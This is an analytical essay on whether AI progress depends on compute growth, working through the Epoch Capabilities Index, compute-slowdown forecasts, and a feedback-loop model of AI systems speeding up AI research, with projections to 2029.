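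Better algorithms are the hardest explanation to test, partly because RL is itself a new method. In principle, an analyst could subtract the contribution of compute and attribute the remaining gains to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a slope of 6.5 ECI points for each factor of *e* (2.72) in training compute, or 4.5 points per doubling. At that slope, training runs that grow 5x a year would add 10.5 points a year even if algorithms did not improve. But scores rose only about 8 points a year before April 2024, so the slope is probably too high, at least for those years. Larger models also tend to be newer and better designed, so comparing models can overstate the effect of compute.

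### Why the two series can't settle it

Capacity growth and ECI score growth each had one clear change of pace in this period, which is compatible with all four explanations. The 90% interval for the estimated date of the ECI change is 17 months wide, so delays of very different lengths are possible. Developers scaled up RL, longer answers and written-out reasoning within a few months of one another, so timing doesn't distinguish between those causes either.

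The world's stock of chips is also only loosely related to the compute used to train any one model. Training compute for each record-setting model would be a more relevant measure, but developers haven't published it for the closed models of 2026.

An ECI point is also not a fixed amount of ability, because the size of the gap between two scores depends on the statistical model behind the index and on the benchmarks it includes. In Epoch AI's analysis, growth in METR's task lengths also sped up by 40% around October 2024, but those tasks are mostly technical too. The two measures could share a bias toward whatever developers were training for.

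Better evidence would come from a developer whose compute stopped growing while its rivals' compute kept growing. Controlled comparisons of the same methods at different amounts of compute would also help.

### Forecasts that tie progress to compute

Ord argues that steady gains need exponentially growing compute. He expected progress to slow appreciably from 2027 onward, but not necessarily much in 2026. He thought developers could still increase RL compute about tenfold before it matched pre-training compute, and perhaps tenfold again after that. New data centers would also help sustain progress. Once those gains ran out, he expected scaling to matter perhaps half as much as before.

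Steady progress in 2026 is therefore not evidence against his view. He also acknowledged that METR's task lengths might keep rising because developers spend more on each answer. The slowdown would then appear in costs before scores.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, estimated the slowdown for pre-training alone. Once spending levels off, compute grows only as fast as price-performance, which he put at 2.2x every two years, or about 1.48x a year. He calculated that pre-training would then scale up 3.3 times more slowly, which implies that its compute had been growing about 3.7x a year (ln 3.7 is about 3.3 times ln 1.48). If price-performance improves only 1.4x a year, the slowdown is 3.9-fold. The estimate leaves out RL and better algorithms, so it doesn't mean that AI systems would improve 3.3 times more slowly.

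Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, do include algorithms. They model METR's task length:

growth of task length = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

growth of algorithmic efficiency = r × growth of experimental compute

Growth here means the logarithm of the yearly factor, so a fall from 4x to 2x a year cuts it in half. The first equation says that better algorithms act like extra training compute. The second says that developers find better algorithms by running experiments, and that over time they need ever more experiments to keep up the same rate of improvement. If training and experimental compute grow together, the two equations combine into

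growth of task length = γ × (1 + r) × growth of compute.

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of task length, whatever the values of γ and r. The full effect is delayed because algorithmic progress takes time to adjust, but at recent growth rates half of the adjustment takes only months.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the first equation by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in a family share nearly the same methods, so the differences between them come mostly from compute. After the researchers corrected for how well each model balanced size and data, a single value of γ, about 0.45, explained 95% of the variation within families. At that value, a model with ten times the compute can complete tasks 2.8 times as long. The evidence comes from only two families, and most of the task lengths are estimates from other benchmarks.

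For the forecast, they used OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, as The Information reported them in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. The results were:

- Agents can do one-month tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continues.
- For one-month tasks at 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.
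- If each further increase in compute also helps less than the last, as the largest models in the test weakly suggest, even one-week tasks arrive seven years late instead of two.

Slower compute growth delays harder milestones more because agents reach more of them after the slowdown. Including the number of researchers in the model changes the result little. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing at its old rate, halving compute growth reduces growth in task length by about 45% instead of 50%.

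The projected dates already look too late. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that task length would keep doubling every seven months, but METR has since put the recent doubling time at about three months. This speedup is also a problem for their model, which starts from the observation that task length and compute had both grown at constant rates. Task length then began growing faster while OpenAI's compute kept growing around 4x a year. If new methods can speed up task length growth without faster compute growth, they could also partly offset a slowdown in compute growth. But the speedup may equally be a temporary effect of RL, in which case task length would go back to growing more slowly for a given growth in compute, just as compute growth fell.

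### A slowdown from 4x to 1.5x, worked through

Suppose that progress follows the logarithm of effective compute, and that a developer's training compute grows 4x a year at first. Its spending then levels off, and compute grows only 1.5x a year because chips keep getting cheaper. The time needed for any given gain stretches by

ln(old yearly growth) ÷ ln(new yearly growth).

If compute growth slows from 4x to 1.5x a year and algorithms don't improve, a year's worth of pre-slowdown progress takes ln 4 ÷ ln 1.5 = 3.4 years. If algorithms improve by a constant 3x a year, effective compute grows 12x a year before the slowdown and 4.5x after it, so a year's worth of pre-slowdown progress takes ln 12 ÷ ln 4.5 = 1.7 years.

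But algorithmic progress may not stay constant, because it depends partly on experiments that need compute. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, it slows by the same factor as compute growth. A gain of 3x a year then falls to 1.4x, and the stretch is again 3.4. The next table adds a case in between, with ECI gains at 6.5 points per factor of *e*.

| What happens to algorithmic gains | Growth of effective compute per year | ECI points per year | Time for the same gain |
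|---|---|---|---|
| No gains before or after | 4x → 1.5x | 9.0 → 2.6 | 3.4 times as long |
| Stay at 3x a year | 12x → 4.5x | 16.2 → 9.8 | 1.7 times as long |
| Fall from 3x to 2x | 12x → 3x | 16.2 → 7.1 | 2.3 times as long |
| Fall from 3x to 1.4x | 12x → 2.1x | 16.2 → 4.7 | 3.4 times as long |

The last column is more reliable than the ECI figures because it doesn't depend on the doubtful slope of 6.5. The record rose nearly 12 points in the eight and a half months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released in April 2026. After the slowdown, the same rise would take 14 months if algorithms kept improving 3x a year, and 29 months if their improvement slowed in proportion to compute growth.

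A milder slowdown is at least as likely at first. If chip spending grows with the cloud companies' cash flow, new capacity would still grow about 1.8x a year. If a developer's compute growth slowed from 4x a year to that rate, the same progress would take 1.5 times as long with constant algorithmic gains, and 2.4 times as long if those gains slowed in proportion. Developers could also postpone the effect by giving final training runs a larger share of their chips.

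### AI systems as a substitute for compute

The main argument against a long slowdown is that AI systems could take over AI research. If they found better algorithms fast enough, capabilities could keep rising on the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for the strongest version, in which AI systems speed up AI progress with no growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs.

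This requires a strong enough feedback loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models do more research, and the research produces better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of its three links:

loop strength = return to research × extra research per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1. If the product is below 1, each round of improvement leads to a smaller one, and growth fades unless outside inputs keep increasing.

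*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sets the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about 3x a year. The third link is 6.5, assuming better algorithms help as much as an equal increase in training compute. The middle link therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one ECI point higher has to make research at least 15% more productive.

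The paper's rough estimate is that engineers become 9% more productive with each point a model gains. In a survey for Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the company's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't shown that AI sped engineers up. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to a factor of 4^(1/16) = 1.09 per point, which gives a loop strength of 0.56.

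Even this figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and engineering is only part of research. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4x to 2x, which would be only 2% to 4% per point.

But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. In an Anthropic test of research decisions, Mythos Preview made a better choice than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

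The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. If algorithms now improve 6x a year and research inputs still grow 3x, the return to research is 1.6 and the threshold falls to about 9%, which is the current estimate. Faster growth in research inputs, such as compute for AI coding, would raise the threshold again. "Not yet" is therefore a reasonable but uncertain reading of the data.

AI research could also make up for slower compute growth without reaching the threshold. If the links keep their strength, the paper's equations imply that in the long run

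growth of effective compute = growth from outside inputs ÷ (1 − loop strength).

A loop strength of 0.56 makes progress 2.3 times as fast as it would be without the loop. Progress still falls in proportion to growth in the outside inputs, so the loop doesn't protect against a slowdown if it stays at that strength. To cancel a 3.4-fold drop in that growth, the loop would have to strengthen to 0.87. That corresponds to 13% to 14% more research per ECI point, which isn't far above the current estimate. The important question for the next few years is therefore how quickly the loop strengthens, even if it never becomes self-sustaining.

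### What could hold the loop back

Scarce compute could weaken the feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research. AI systems doing research need experiments as much as human researchers do, and more ideas are of little use without chips to test them on. The data on how far research labor can replace experimental compute are inconclusive.

Some algorithms also pay off only in large training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme case, in which

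capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T stops growing, better algorithms help only until A reaches T, and capability then stays at T² however many more the researchers find. The reply is that developers may have found methods that suit growing compute because that is what they were looking for. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, and AI systems could help with that search.

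Today's agents also run out of ideas quickly. METR had them speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors need roughly $2,500 of labor for each 1% improvement. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run.

AI might also improve only the parts of the process that a computer can easily check. Progress would then speed up briefly before depending on the parts that AI couldn't improve. For instance, if a program already uses its chips at 50% of their peak speed, optimization can at most double its speed. Even if agents permanently sped up programming and mathematics, that wouldn't necessarily help with tasks where success is harder to judge.

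### Predictions for 2027 to 2029

Those who expect compute to determine the pace of AI progress predict a slowdown within this period, but for different reasons. Ord's date of 2027 is based on falling returns to RL and longer answers, so he could be right even if spending on chips is still rising fast. Whitfill and colleagues expect little change before OpenAI's compute growth slows around 2028, and most of the delays they forecast come after 2029. Nesov's estimate applies only once spending has leveled off.

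Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Such a system wouldn't necessarily speed up progress, since the feedback from AI improving AI could still be too weak or chips too scarce. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, while superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting competitions, gave a median of 8%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives no date but doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

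The ECI puts these predictions on a common scale. If Epoch AI's trend continues, the record score will be about 170 at the start of 2027 and 184 a year later. The next table assumes that compute growth then falls from 4x to 1.5x a year, and applies the delays worked out above to the current pace of 14 points a year.

| From the start of 2028 | ECI points per year | Record at the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
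| The trend continues | 14 | 212 |
| Compute slows, algorithms keep improving 3x a year | 8.5 | 201 |
| Compute slows and algorithms slow with it | 4 | 192 |

If effective compute grew three times as fast, the record would rise about 42 points a year, more than it rose in total from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

An acceleration would be easier to spot than a slowdown. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months. If progress slowed to 8.5 points a year, the record would take about eight months to fall below the range in which Epoch AI expects 90% of new records. At 4 points a year, it would take four or five months.
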